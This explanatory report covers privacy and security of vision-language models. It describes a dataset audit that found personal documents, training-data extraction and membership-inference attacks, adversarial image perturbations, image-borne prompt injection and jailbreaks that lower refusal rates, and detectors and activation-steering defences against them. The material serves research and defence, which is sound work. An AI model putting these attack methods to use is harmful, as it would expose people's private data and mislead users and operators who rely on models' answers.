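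Hong and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1% of the collection, or 12.8 million samples, in April 2025. About a fifth of the image links no longer worked. They used software to extract text from the images, then searched that text and the captions using keywords and Presidio, a Microsoft tool for detecting names, identity numbers and similar details. Presidio produced many false alarms, such as flagging random strings of digits as account numbers, so they inspected the flagged samples and counted only those they could confirm.

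The auditors counted résumés strictly. A keyword search found 3,770 candidates, of which 3,634 were still online. Only 805 were legible documents that didn't look fake. For 168 of those, the auditors found a real person on LinkedIn or elsewhere who matched the document on at least three details, such as job title, city and graduation year. Scaling this up gives an estimate of 136,000 to 200,000 such résumés in the whole collection. Some listed a disability, a passport number or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

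To test the face blurring, the auditors ran a second face detector on 100,000 random samples. It found faces in 1,445 images where the curators' detector had found none, and a manual check confirmed human faces in 854 of them. The auditors estimate that the script leaves faces unblurred in 100 to 119 million images across the whole collection. Most of these faces are very small, which makes identification harder, though some are clear. Both estimates are lower bounds, because the auditors could only count what their tools found.

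CommonPool also included images of credit cards with security codes, driving licences, passports and children's birth certificates. Removing such an image from its original page may not help if the dataset links to a copy elsewhere. One military document showing a US social security number had apparently been posted by its owner on social media, but CommonPool linked to a copy on an image-hosting site.

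Whether a model trained on CommonPool can reveal a particular résumé depends on what the model retains, and none of this proves that it can, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge.

### Why models memorise rare and repeated samples

Vitaly Feldman, a computer scientist, proposed a definition of memorisation in 2020 that compares two versions of the same training run. For a sample *i* in a training set *S*,

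mem(*i*) = P(correct on *i* | trained on *S*) − P(correct on *i* | trained on *S* without *i*)

The probabilities are averages over many training runs, because training involves chance. Suppose the insurer's assistant gives the right verdict on an ordinary photograph of a dented door 95% of the time if that claim was in its training set, and 94% of the time if it wasn't. The memorisation score is the difference, 0.01, which is small because the model can learn the same thing from thousands of other dented doors. For the vintage car, the figures might be 90% and 20%, for a score of 0.70. Nothing else in the training set resembles the car, so training can lower the loss on that claim only by fitting the model to details of that one photograph.

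This kind of memorisation can also help the model. If another car of the same make appears later, the model may do better on it because it memorised the first. Feldman argued that when data contains many rare subjects, a model may have to memorise some samples to reach the best possible accuracy.

Repetition works differently, because a picture that appears 100 times in the training set contributes to parameter updates about 100 times as often as a picture that appears once. The effect on output can be much more than proportional. Nikhil Kandpal, Eric Wallace and Colin Raffel found in 2022 that language models generated a passage present ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a passage present once. A sample can also be both rare and repeated. A résumé describes one person, but 20 of the 168 that Hong and colleagues counted had copies on several image-hosting sites.

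How much a model leaks also depends on its training schedule. Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Vision-Language Models*, point out that LLaVA's developers fine-tuned it on 158,000 conversations about images for only one to three passes, whereas developers of older, smaller models often made hundreds. With fewer passes, a model retains less of any one sample. The researchers also expect a model to retain more from fine-tuning than from pretraining, since later training partly overwrites what came before. That would put the insurer's private claims at greater risk, because they are in the last and smallest dataset.

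### Recovering training images

The most direct form of disclosure is extraction, in which someone recovers a training sample from the model. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and other researchers extracted more than a thousand training images from various diffusion models, according to a summary by Hong and colleagues. Most of those images came from small models trained on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures. The team recovered about 100 from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, by prompting it with the captions of 350,000 of the most duplicated images in its training set. The rate was therefore roughly 1 in 3,500, even among the images most likely to be extracted.

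The team identified memorised images by generating many pictures from the same caption and checking whether they were nearly identical. A caption normally gives a different picture each time because the starting noise is random, but when the caption belonged to a memorised image, many of the pictures were almost the same. A developer can run this test before releasing a model, and can confirm a match by comparing the output with the training set.

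The attack needed captions from the training data, so only people who had the dataset or could guess its contents could use it. Hong and colleagues later removed this limit by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion to reproduce training images without the original captions. They also found that fine-tuning could amplify the leakage of memorised samples. Someone with a copy of a released model's parameters might therefore recover more training data than a low extraction rate suggests.

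A vision-language model would leak the vintage car in text, as a description or an address, while an image-text encoder returns only embeddings. An outsider may still be able to learn from either model that a sample was in the training set, even if they can't recover its content.

### Membership inference as a hypothesis test

The result of membership inference can be sensitive by itself. If a hospital trained a model only on scans of lung cancer patients, showing that someone's scan was in the training set reveals that the person has lung cancer. The same test can help the owner of a photograph prove that a company trained a model on it without permission.

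Statisticians would treat this as a choice between two hypotheses: the developer trained the model with the sample, or without it. The tester measures something about the model's behaviour on the sample, such as its loss *ℓ*, and compares how likely that value is under each hypothesis:

Λ = p(*ℓ* | trained with the sample) / p(*ℓ* | trained without it)

Λ is the likelihood ratio. If the tester knows both distributions, calling a sample a member whenever Λ exceeds a cut-off gives the highest possible detection rate for any chosen false positive rate (the Neyman–Pearson lemma).

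The tester doesn't know the distributions, but can estimate them with shadow models, which are imitations of the target model trained on similar data. Half of them have the sample in their training set and half don't. LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack that Carlini and others published in 2022, measures the sample's score on every shadow model and fits a normal distribution to each half. (LiRA first rescales the model's confidence so that the values follow a bell curve more closely. The example below uses the loss directly.)

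Suppose the target model's loss on the vintage car is 0.2. Shadow models trained with the photograph have a mean loss of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2, while those trained without it have a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The height of a normal curve at *ℓ* is

p(*ℓ*) = 1 / (σ√(2π)) × exp(−(*ℓ* − μ)² / 2σ²)

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. The first curve has a height of 1.76 at 0.2, and the second has a height of 0.079. The ratio is about 22, so a loss this low is 22 times as likely if the photograph was in the training set.

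A photograph of an ordinary dented door might also have a loss of 0.2. But if the shadow models average 0.25 when trained with that photograph and 0.30 when trained without it, both with a standard deviation of 0.2, the ratio is only 1.1. The loss is low because the picture is easy. Early methods applied one cut-off to every sample's loss, so they would have treated the door and the vintage car alike. The best current attacks adjust for the difficulty of each sample, as *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) explains.

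The probability that the photograph is a member depends on both the ratio and how likely membership was beforehand. If membership and non-membership had been equally likely, a ratio of 22 would make the photograph 22 times as likely to be a member as not, a probability of about 96%. If only one in 1,000 photographs like it had been in the training set, the same ratio would raise the probability to about 2%.

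An average score can hide severe leakage of a few samples. Most studies report the AUC, which measures how well an attack's scores separate members of the training set from non-members. If a model completely exposed 1% of its training samples and revealed nothing about the rest, the AUC would be 0.505, almost the same as guessing. But at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack would identify 1.1% of members, eleven times what guessing would achieve, and nearly all of those identified members would be the exposed samples. Carlini and others therefore recommended reporting the detection rate at a very low false positive rate, and Das and colleagues follow them.

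### Three tests on vision-language models

Shadow models take a lot of computation, and *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) considers them computationally infeasible for the large language models inside vision-language models. The paper's method needs only the target model, but the tester must be able to see the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of a word).

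The tester first asks the model to describe the image. The tester then feeds the image, the instruction and the description back in, and reads the probabilities at each position in the text. The idea is that a model will be more certain when describing an image from its training set. Li, Wu and colleagues measure uncertainty with the Rényi entropy,

H_α(p) = (1 / (1 − α)) × log Σⱼ pⱼ^α

where pⱼ is the probability of token j and α controls how much weight the likeliest tokens get. With α at 0.5 and only two possible tokens, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.47, and equal probabilities give 0.69. Their score, MaxRényi-K%, is the average entropy over the K% of positions where the model is least certain. A low score suggests membership.

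The membership inference test used two sets of images. The Flickr set has 300 members from MS COCO, an older collection of Flickr photographs that many developers use for training, and 300 non-members uploaded to Flickr from January 2024 onwards. The DALL-E set pairs web images from the training data with images that DALL-E 2 generated from their captions. On the Flickr set, the best AUC was 0.743 for LLaVA, 0.795 for MiniGPT-4 and 0.697 for LLaMA-Adapter. On the DALL-E set, the best AUC for MiniGPT-4 was 0.563.

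They also tried GPT-4, which returned only the five most likely tokens at each position, so they had to assume equal probabilities for all the others. They got an AUC of 0.815 on the DALL-E set and 0.630 on the Flickr set. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed what it trained GPT-4 on, so nobody outside the company can confirm which images were in the training data. The higher score shows that the method can separate web images from DALL-E's imitations of them, but not that it can detect which images GPT-4 was trained on.

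Hu and colleagues studied fine-tuning data and assumed a tester with less access, who sees only the model's written answers and can change its temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. They trained a LLaVA model themselves, so they knew which samples were members, and compared its answers with the reference answers for 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. The answers for members were slightly closer to the reference, but the AUC was only 0.567.

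Hu and colleagues made membership easier to detect with two changes. First, they compared the model's answers at different temperatures. As the temperature rose, answers for members moved away from the reference answers faster than answers for non-members, because the model had been more certain about members to begin with. Second, they judged small sets of samples together, such as one patient's scans, where either all or none were in the training data. With sets of five, the AUC for LLaVA rose above 0.8. If the five signals were independent and normally distributed, averaging them would raise an AUC of 0.567 to only about 0.65, so the temperature comparison probably contributes a good deal.

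The test for whether a sample was in the training data has four versions, which differ in what the tester needs. In the first, the tester has data similar to the training data and uses it to train a shadow model. This is more realistic for fine-tuning than for pretraining, since LLaVA takes about a day to train on eight graphics processors. In the second, the tester already knows whether a few samples were in the training data. In the third, the tester has only the samples in question and their reference answers. In the fourth, the tester has only the images and checks whether the model describes each one similarly when asked repeatedly.

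In the third study, *Image Corruption-Inspired Membership Inference Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) test whether an image was in a model's training set by blurring or compressing it and comparing how the model processes the two versions. They expect the damage to make less difference if the model was trained on the image. They compare the model's embeddings of the two versions when they have full access to it, and its descriptions when they can see only its answers. On LLaVA-1.5 with the Flickr set, the two embeddings were visibly more similar for training images than for other images. The gap was smaller for descriptions.

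The embedding test is particularly weak on LLaVA-1.5 because the model's visual encoder is OpenAI's CLIP, whose training images are also undisclosed. Even if an MS COCO photograph was in LLaVA's own training data, the stability of its embedding may depend more on whether OpenAI trained CLIP on it, or on how easy it is to encode, than on LLaVA's training.

### Do these tests measure membership?

A fair test needs members and non-members that differ only in membership. Researchers who study a finished model rarely have such a set, because the developer didn't hold back a random part of the data. They collect non-members afterwards, so the two groups may differ in ways unrelated to the model.

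Das and colleagues tested how much this matters by building "blind" attacks that never query the model. On eight published evaluation sets for text and image models, the blind attacks beat the best reported results. In one set, WikiMIA, the members come from old Wikipedia pages and the non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. A simple classifier based on the words in each passage detected 94.7% of members at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 43.2% for the best attack that queries the model.

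Careful matching still left members and non-members distinguishable. In LAION-MI, a dataset for testing text-to-image models, the non-members come from a multilingual relative of LAION. Their captions were translated into English, and images were selected so that the two groups looked alike on average. Das and colleagues still detected 8.9% of members at a 1% false positive rate using captions alone. The best attack with access to a model had detected 2.5%.

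Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models*, applied the same idea to the two image sets from Li, Wu and colleagues. They trained a small image classifier on half of each set and tested it on the other half, without using any vision-language model. Because the classifier learned from labelled examples, it might have used differences that the real attacks ignore. They therefore made two more sets, each containing only members or only non-members, with images from different sources. An attack that measured membership should score about 50% on both. The table gives the AUCs for LLaVA-1.5.

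| Images compared | Best attack on the model | Classifier that sees only the images |
|---|---|---|
| Flickr set | 66.6% | 99.1% |
| DALL-E set | 71.8% | 87.4% |
| Two groups of members | 84.8% | 97.3% |
| Two groups of non-members | 79.9% | 99.6% |

MaxRényi-K% was the best attack in every row. It did better when there was no difference in membership, which is strong evidence that it responds to the kind of image. Old and new photographs show different objects and come from different cameras, and a model may describe some kinds with more confidence. A photographer who set the cut-off using recent pictures as non-members might therefore falsely accuse a company of training on an old picture.

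When researchers remove these differences, most of the signal disappears. Zhu and colleagues drew members and non-members at random from the same data for four families of open models, and existing attacks did only slightly better than chance. Classifiers they trained directly on the models' internal embeddings, where traces of training images should be easiest to find, also separated the two groups poorly.

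*OpenLVLM-MIA* (Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues, 2025) built a version of LLaVA entirely from public data, so that it could verify whether each image was used in training. Its benchmark has 6,000 images, with 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members for each of three training stages. Trying to separate members from non-members using the images alone gave AUCs between 0.515 and 0.583, compared with 0.949 for the Flickr set. The two groups still differed by a statistically significant amount in the first two stages, but existing attacks scored about 0.5, which is chance.

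These results undermine the earlier scores, but they don't show that the models keep training data private. Both studies tested large models that had been trained on most of their data only once or a few times, and the AUC could be near 0.5 even if a small number of samples were exposed. The attacks also didn't use LiRA's comparison with shadow models, which might find more exposed samples.

Zhu and colleagues identify three situations in which membership inference still works. The first is when a developer fine-tunes a model on a small dataset for several passes. The second is when the tester has the exact text that accompanied the image in training, which may differ from the original caption because developers often replace captions with new ones. The third is when the tester judges many samples together, as Hu and colleagues did. The insurer meets the first condition if it makes several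 passes through its 50,000 claims, and a former assessor with copies of the verdicts would meet the second.

Li, Wu and colleagues also responded to the objection. They made synthetic images of shapes and characters that a researcher can split at random before fine-tuning a model on one half. The random split guarantees a fair comparison, but the images have little in common with family photographs. Das and colleagues recommend using models whose developers set aside a random part of the original data, and suggest random subsets of DataComp for this purpose.

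### Deleting exposed samples

If the insurer had a reliable list of its most exposed claims, it could delete them and retrain the assistant. This protects the people in the deleted claims, but may not protect others. In 2022, Carlini and others ranked the training samples of image classifiers by how easily a membership attack identified them, and removed the most exposed. After retraining, some samples that had been safe became exposed. They called this the privacy onion effect, because removing one layer reveals another.

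A photograph's exposure depends on the rest of the data, which helps to explain the result. Suppose the insurer has photographs of two vintage cars of similar make, and the first is slightly more unusual. When both are in the training data, the model can use what it learns from one to fit the other. If the insurer deletes the first and retrains the model, the data contains nothing similar to the second, so the model can fit it only by memorising its details. The second photograph's likelihood ratio might rise from 5 to 20 even though the photograph itself hasn't changed.

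Something similar can happen with text. Hong and colleagues cite research in which removing personal information from training data led a model to memorise some of the personal information that remained. A developer who deletes the risky training samples flagged by an audit tool such as ConceptLens therefore has to train a new model and audit it again, because the second audit may also flag samples. The experiments on the onion effect used small image classifiers, so the size of the effect in vision-language models is uncertain.

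Deletion is still right when the developer should not have held the sample, such as a stranger's passport. But it lowers everyone's risk less reliably than changing how the model learns.

### Deduplication and differential privacy

Deduplication removes repeated samples, which are among those a generator is most likely to reproduce. It takes little work, because a developer does it once before training, and it usually reduces accuracy only slightly, since the extra copies teach the model little that is new. Copies are hard to recognise because hashes miss any that a website has resized or re-encoded, so developers also need to compare embeddings. Even perfect deduplication doesn't protect the vintage car, which appears only once.

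Differential privacy covers rare samples too. It limits how much any one sample can change the result of training. A training method has this property if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one sample, and any set *R* of possible trained models,

P(model in *R* | trained on *D*) ≤ e^ε × P(model in *R* | trained on *D′*) + δ

Here ε sets the strength of the guarantee, with smaller values giving more privacy, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. If δ is zero, no membership test can obtain a true likelihood ratio above e^ε. With ε at 1, the limit is about 2.7, so the ratio of 22 in the earlier example would be impossible, since it requires an ε of at least 3.1.

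The usual method limits how much each sample can affect each parameter update, then adds random noise. This slows training and generally lowers accuracy. Accuracy tends to fall most on rare subjects, because the model has few other samples to learn from. It is also harder to protect a small dataset without losing accuracy. Each of the insurer's 50,000 claims affects the result more than one pair among 400 million would, so hiding its influence takes relatively more noise.

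The guarantee of differential privacy also weakens when training examples are repeated. If the training set contains five copies of a photograph, the limit on the likelihood ratio for all five together is e^(5ε), or about 148 when ε is 1. A developer who relies on differential privacy therefore has to remove duplicates before training.

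## How do adversarial inputs work, and can they be caught before the model answers?

Deduplication and differential privacy change what a model learns, so they don't help against someone who attacks the model once it is in use. For example, a claimant can upload a faintly altered photograph of an intact door without tampering with the insurer's training data. The insurer then has to detect the attack from that photograph alone, while the customer waits for a reply.

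### Raising the loss within a pixel budget

During training, the images stay fixed and the program adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss. An attacker can turn this round by leaving the parameters fixed and adjusting the image to raise the loss. Written as a formula, the attacker looks for

max L(f(x + δ, t), y), over every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the image as a list of pixel values, t is the text that comes with it, and f is the trained model. The perturbation δ is a list of small numbers, one to add to each pixel value. The correct answer is y, and the loss L is high when the model gives y a low probability. The norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the budget ε is the limit the attacker sets on it. On the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 8 lets a value of 120 end up anywhere from 112 to 128, a change people rarely notice. An attacker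 who wants one particular wrong answer lowers the loss for that answer instead of raising the loss for y.

NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* applies this to PaliGemma 2, an open vision-language model from Google, and a photograph of a red traffic light. The question is always "should I stop or go?", and the model answers "stop" when given the original photograph. The attacker can change only the image, but has a full copy of the model and can read the score it gives each possible next token. The attacker alters the image step by step to lower the loss, which is the score for "stop" minus the score for "go". After four steps, "stop" scored 13.1 and "go" scored 11.8, so "stop" was still 3.7 times as likely. After 20 steps, "go" scored 13.7 and "stop" scored 5.6, so "go" was about 3,400 times as likely, though the picture still showed a red light.

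PaliGemma 2 can produce any token in its vocabulary, whereas an older image classifier with two classes could be wrong in only one way. NVIDIA used the same method to make PaliGemma 2 answer "eject", which the designers of a driving system may never have planned for. The demonstration covers one photograph and one question, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works.

Many vision-language models use a public visual encoder such as CLIP, so an attacker can design adversarial images using the encoder alone. Li and colleagues describe attacks that push an image's embedding as far as possible from its original position, or towards the embedding of an unrelated text. Other perturbations delay the token that ends a reply, so the model generates a longer reply and the operator pays for the extra computation.

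An attacker who can't alter the whole image may still control part of it, for example by putting a sticker, called an adversarial patch, on an object. The patch can be plainly visible, so the pixel budget doesn't apply. NVIDIA found its own patch too brittle to work as a real sticker because its position had to be exact to the pixel.

### Text, hidden instructions and forbidden answers

Some adversarial inputs don't depend on faint changes. Suppose a claimant photographs an undamaged car with a note on the windscreen that reads "assessed as a write-off". The assistant may read the note correctly but give it more weight than the bodywork. The note is visible to people too, and small changes to the pixels wouldn't remove it, so a detector that looks for fragile patterns would find nothing.

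A prompt injection puts instructions in the model's input, and the victim is usually the user. An assistant that searches the web or works from screenshots processes images the user didn't choose, and one of them may contain such instructions. NVIDIA gives the example of a banner advertisement in a browser, where an outsider controls part of the screen. The developer's mistake is letting the model treat retrieved material as if it came from the user. The harm to the victim is much the same whether the instructions are readable text or encoded in a perturbation, although the difference matters a lot for detection.

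In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants an answer that the developer has forbidden. *VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) distinguishes jailbreaks from misleading attacks, which produce false answers that look harmless, as in the traffic-light example. The model may understand a jailbreak correctly, so the detector has to recognise a harmful request rather than a mistake by the model. Li and colleagues point out that the picture and the text can each look harmless and be harmful only together, so checking them separately isn't enough.

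These categories overlap, since an attacker can use a perturbation to carry out a jailbreak. An input may also contain the trigger for a backdoor planted during training, but that fault began in the data.

### Why images widen the attack surface

Text is made of discrete tokens from a fixed vocabulary, but pixel values can change by tiny amounts, and an attacker with access to the model can calculate how each change would affect the loss. The version of PaliGemma 2 in NVIDIA's demonstration takes images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the attacker has 150,528 numbers to adjust. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes image input as a continuous, high-dimensional attack surface and cites an attack that got vision-language models to answer 96% of the unsafe questions in AdvBench, a standard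 collection.

The other reason is that developers have mostly used written requests to train models to refuse. Adding a picture changes the model's internal state, which may stop it from refusing. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Bodin and colleagues, 2026) added jailbreak images to harmful requests that each model had refused as plain text. In one test of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the refusal rate fell from 100% to 15.9%.

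The size of that fall depends heavily on how one counts refusals. The 15.9% comes from a search for stock refusal phrases at the start of the answer. Yin and colleagues also had another language model judge the answers, and it counted evasive replies and softer refusals as well. By that method, refusal rates with an image were between 81% and 95% across the models and settings they tested. Images seem to weaken refusal, but the phrase search probably exaggerates the effect.

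### Does the answer survive small changes to the image?

An adversarial perturbation depends on precise pixel values, so small changes to the image can disrupt it, while an ordinary photo of a dog remains recognizable after slight blurring. Stability detectors use this difference by altering the image slightly and measuring how much the model's embedding or answer changes.

VALD, by Kadvil and colleagues, checks for adversarial images in two stages. The program first makes ten altered copies of the image using large crops, masked pixels, blur and JPEG compression. The model's visual encoder turns the original and the copies into embeddings in a single batch, and the program averages the cosine similarity between the original and each copy. If the average is above a cut-off, the program treats the image as clean and the model answers as usual. Kadvil and colleagues set the cut-off using only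 clean images, with no examples of attacks, so that about 5% of the clean images fall below it.

For the remaining images, the model writes a caption for the original and for each copy. A small text encoder turns the captions into embeddings, and the program calculates how similar each caption is to all the others. It scales each caption's similarities to sum to 1, which gives a profile Q, and compares the profiles of captions i and j using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

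D(Qᵢ ‖ Qⱼ) = Σₖ Qᵢ(k) × log( Qᵢ(k) / Qⱼ(k) )

The divergence is zero when two profiles match and grows as they differ more. If ten captions describe a dog with a frisbee and one describes a fire hydrant, the hydrant caption's profile will diverge from the others. When any divergence exceeds a second cut-off, the program flags the image and gives all the captions, but not the image, to a larger language model. That model writes one final answer from the details that most captions share.

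Kadvil and colleagues tested VALD against three misleading attacks on 1,000 photographs from MS COCO. MF-ii and MixAttack use the parameters of the target's visual encoder, while M-Attack works without access to the target. The table gives detection rates after both stages.

| Model | False positive rate | MF-ii | MixAttack | M-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4.0% | 99.8% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
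| MiniGPT-v2 | 4.6% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 7.0% | 98.7% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

The lowest rates are for Qwen3-VL, the newest of the three. Many of the missed images there were probably failed attacks that barely changed the caption. When Kadvil and colleagues skipped detection and applied the full defence to every image, the quality of the captions under MixAttack rose only from 0.704 to 0.705. (The score is the similarity between the model's caption and a human one, and an undefended Qwen3-VL scored 0.723 on clean photographs.)

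A normal caption took 1.8 seconds. An image that passed the first stage took 1.9 seconds, and one that went through the whole process took 22.9. If 95% of images are clean, the average is 3.8 seconds. At that rate, only about 57% of flagged images are adversarial, again because clean images far outnumber adversarial ones. False alarms matter less for VALD than for a detector that rejects flagged images, because a user whose clean image is flagged still gets an answer, only more slowly. Captions for clean images are as good as they were without the defence.

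VALD's cut-offs don't carry over perfectly to new kinds of photographs. With cut-offs set on MS COCO, it flagged more clean images from Flickr8k, another collection of captioned photographs. The choice of alterations matters even more. A version of VALD that used only crops gave no protection against M-Attack, whose design already includes cropping. The caption score was 0.359 with crops alone, 0.360 with no defence and 0.673 with the full mixture of alterations.

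VALD's tests didn't include jailbreaks, and checking for stability may not reveal them. The caption comparison in its second stage comes from JailGuard, an earlier detector that Liang and colleagues tested on six jailbreaks. JailGuard's average AUC was 48% on two vision-language models and 59% on a third. A written request stays legible after light blurring or cropping, so the model's answers to the altered copies may agree with one another. This can't fully explain the poor results, because on LLaVA-1.6 JailGuard also failed on the two jailbreaks that use perturbations. On CogVLM, another vision-language model, it reached AUCs of 80% and 70% on the same two.

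### Do the image and the text agree?

Another family of detectors compares the image with related text. MirrorCheck has the model caption the image, uses a text-to-image model to generate a new picture from the caption, and compares the two pictures' embeddings. If a perturbation makes the model caption a dog as a fire hydrant, the new picture will show a hydrant and the similarity will be low. CIDER measures the similarity between the user's text and the image before and after denoising the image. A large change suggests that the removed noise was adversarial.

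In Liang and colleagues' tests, MirrorCheck had an AUC of 91% on one perturbation-based jailbreak against LLaVA-1.6 but 35% on the same attack against Qwen2.5-VL. CIDER reached 94% on a flowchart-based jailbreak against Qwen2.5-VL. On MML, a jailbreak that disguises a request and splits it between the image and the text, CIDER scored between 15% and 24% on all three models, which means it usually rated the attacks as less suspicious than benign inputs.

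Methods that measure agreement between image and text can miss attacks that don't need a mismatch. The photograph of the car with a false note on its windscreen matches the caption "a car with a note that reads 'assessed as a write-off'". A harmful request can also match a harmful picture. These methods work best on misleading perturbations, where the model's description of the scene differs from the scene itself.

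### Reading the model's hidden states

As an input passes through a language model, each layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. A detector that reads these numbers can act before the model produces its first word, without needing altered copies of the image. Because the detector needs access to the hidden states, a firm that rents a closed model through an online service can't run one.

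Liang and colleagues designed their detector, Learning to Detect (LoD), for attacks that its developers haven't seen. They began with 100 pairs of plain inputs, each with one safe and one openly harmful request, and no jailbreaks. For each layer they trained a simple classifier, which they call a safety concept activation vector:

C(e) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · e + b)))

Here, e is the hidden state at the end of the input, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The classifier outputs a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the input is to be unsafe. LoD keeps the layers where this classifier was at least 90% accurate on new plain inputs. In these models, accuracy passed 90% as early as the fourth layer.

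A jailbreak tends to score between safe requests and openly harmful ones, but the ranges for safe and attacked inputs overlap considerably, so the score at a single layer can't separate them. LoD therefore uses the pattern of scores across layers. It trains an autoencoder, a small network that compresses a list of numbers and then rebuilds it, on the scores of 320 safe inputs. The autoencoder rebuilds familiar patterns well but unfamiliar ones badly, so LoD uses the sum of the squared differences between the original and rebuilt scores as the anomaly score.

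In an invented example with three layers, a safe input might have scores of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.08, which the autoencoder rebuilds as 0.06, 0.09 and 0.08, giving an anomaly score of 0.0002. A jailbreak with scores of 0.40, 0.70 and 0.50 might be rebuilt as 0.10, 0.15 and 0.10, giving an anomaly score of 0.55. Liang and colleagues' cut-off for LLaVA-1.6 was 0.25, so LoD would flag the jailbreak.

The comparison also included two earlier methods that use the model's internal signals. HiddenDetect checks hidden states for signs of a refusal, and GradSafe uses gradients, which measure how the loss changes with the model's parameters. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.6 on the six jailbreaks.

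| Detector | Average AUC | Lowest AUC | Average detection rate at 1% false positives | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard | 47.6% | 34.5% | 0.5% | 15.2 |
| MirrorCheck | 56.2% | 35.7% | 0.4% | 2.0 |
| CIDER | 44.3% | 19.7% | 4.7% | 0.9 |
| GradSafe | 63.5% | 3.5% | 9.0% | 0.9 |
| HiddenDetect | 82.3% | 32.7% | 26.5% | 0.7 |
| LoD | 98.2% | 96.5% | 48.7% | 0.25 |

LoD is the fastest and by far the most consistent. It took 0.25 to 0.62 seconds per input across the three models, and training its parts took 14 seconds. But its AUC of 98% overstates how well it would work in a busy service. When Liang and colleagues allowed only 1% false positives, LoD caught 49% of the jailbreaks on LLaVA-1.6, 76% on Qwen2.5-VL and 72% on CogVLM. It caught none of the MML attacks on any of the three models.

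With a looser cut-off, meant to flag about 10% of safe inputs, LoD's F1 score for MML attacks on LLaVA-1.6 was 0.955. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, so a score that high requires a detection rate of at least 91%. Raising the false-positive rate from 1% to 10% therefore takes the detector from missing every MML attack to catching nearly all of them. A few safe inputs must have higher anomaly scores than the attacks. Liang and colleagues found one such case, a harmless request to write Python code that would reproduce a figure.

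GradSafe had the opposite strengths. Its AUC was at least 98% on MML for all three models, but 3.5% on one of the perturbation-based jailbreaks against LLaVA-1.6. An operator might combine the two detectors, but their false positives would add up unless they fell on the same inputs.

The test set also has a problem similar to the one that inflated results for membership inference. The safe inputs came from one benchmark, MM-Vet2, and most of the attacks were built from another, MM-SafetyBench, so a detector could partly be telling the two benchmarks apart. Liang and colleagues also used LoD to score harmless questions on art, computer science and mathematics from a third benchmark. On LLaVA-1.6, these questions had average anomaly scores between 0.03 and 0.11, compared with 0.48 to 0.90 for the attacks, so it is unlikely that LoD merely reacts to unfamiliar subjects. A harder test would use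 harmless inputs in the same format as the attacks, such as flowcharts of a recipe or a washing machine's instructions.

Hidden states may also reveal prompt injections. In *SALLIE*, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) use one design to detect jailbreaks and prompt injections in both text and images, with only one pass through the model before it answers. They tested three small open models with a shared configuration, one in which they tuned only the cut-off, and one they calibrated fully. They conclude that the approach is promising but requires calibration, so an operator who changes the underlying model can't assume that the old detector will still work.

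### Defences based on a single direction

Some defences edit hidden states to correct an input's effect instead of flagging the input. A hidden state with 4,096 numbers is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, called activation space, and a change from one state to another has a direction in that space. If images shift hidden states in a consistent direction that makes the model less likely to refuse, subtracting that shift might restore refusal.

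Yin and colleagues audited this idea in July 2026. For each request, they recorded the hidden state at one layer with an ordinary image and without any image, and took the difference, Δh. Averaging over many requests gave a typical direction d, of length 1. When a jailbreak image arrived, they replaced the hidden state h with

h′ = h − ‖Δh‖ d

where ‖Δh‖ is the size of the push that an ordinary image gives that request. In the middle layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, this raised the refusal rate from 15.9% to 61.9%. Subtracting a random direction of the same size left it at 15.9%, so the improvement didn't come from disturbing the model in general. The image direction beat the random one by a statistically clear margin in 13 of 15 settings, made up of five models with three layers each. It beat it in 11 after a correction for running many tests at once.

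Four other candidates were tested in the same 15 settings: a refusal direction derived from text alone, a jailbreak-specific direction (the extra push that jailbreak images give compared with ordinary images), a written instruction to ignore the image, and the random control. No candidate was best everywhere. The image direction did well on LLaVA-1.5 and Pixtral-12B, with no measurable loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. The jailbreak-specific direction was strongest on Qwen2-VL-2B. The written instruction worked best on Qwen2.5-VL, also with no measurable loss of accuracy, but it lowered accuracy on Pixtral by about four percentage points.

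Directions didn't transfer between models either. LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B have hidden states of the same length, so Yin and colleagues could try each model's direction in the other. The two directions were almost at right angles, with cosine similarities below 0.04, and swapping them restored essentially no refusals. Calibration takes only minutes and needs no jailbreak examples, so repeating it for each model takes little work. The benefit is less certain, because the average improvement from the image direction shrank from 41 percentage points to 8 when a language model judged the refusals.

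In the audit, ordinary images and jailbreak images pushed the hidden state in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 in every setting and 0.95 in the middle layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B. A detector that checked only for this direction would therefore flag ordinary images too. In that LLaVA layer, jailbreak images pushed the state further than ordinary ones did, and classifiers trained on the hidden states separated the two with an AUC of about 99%.

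### Is detection easier than getting the answer right?

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector robust to every perturbation up to a distance ε can be used to build a classifier robust up to ε/2. Detecting a perturbed image is therefore closer in difficulty to classifying it correctly than it might seem.
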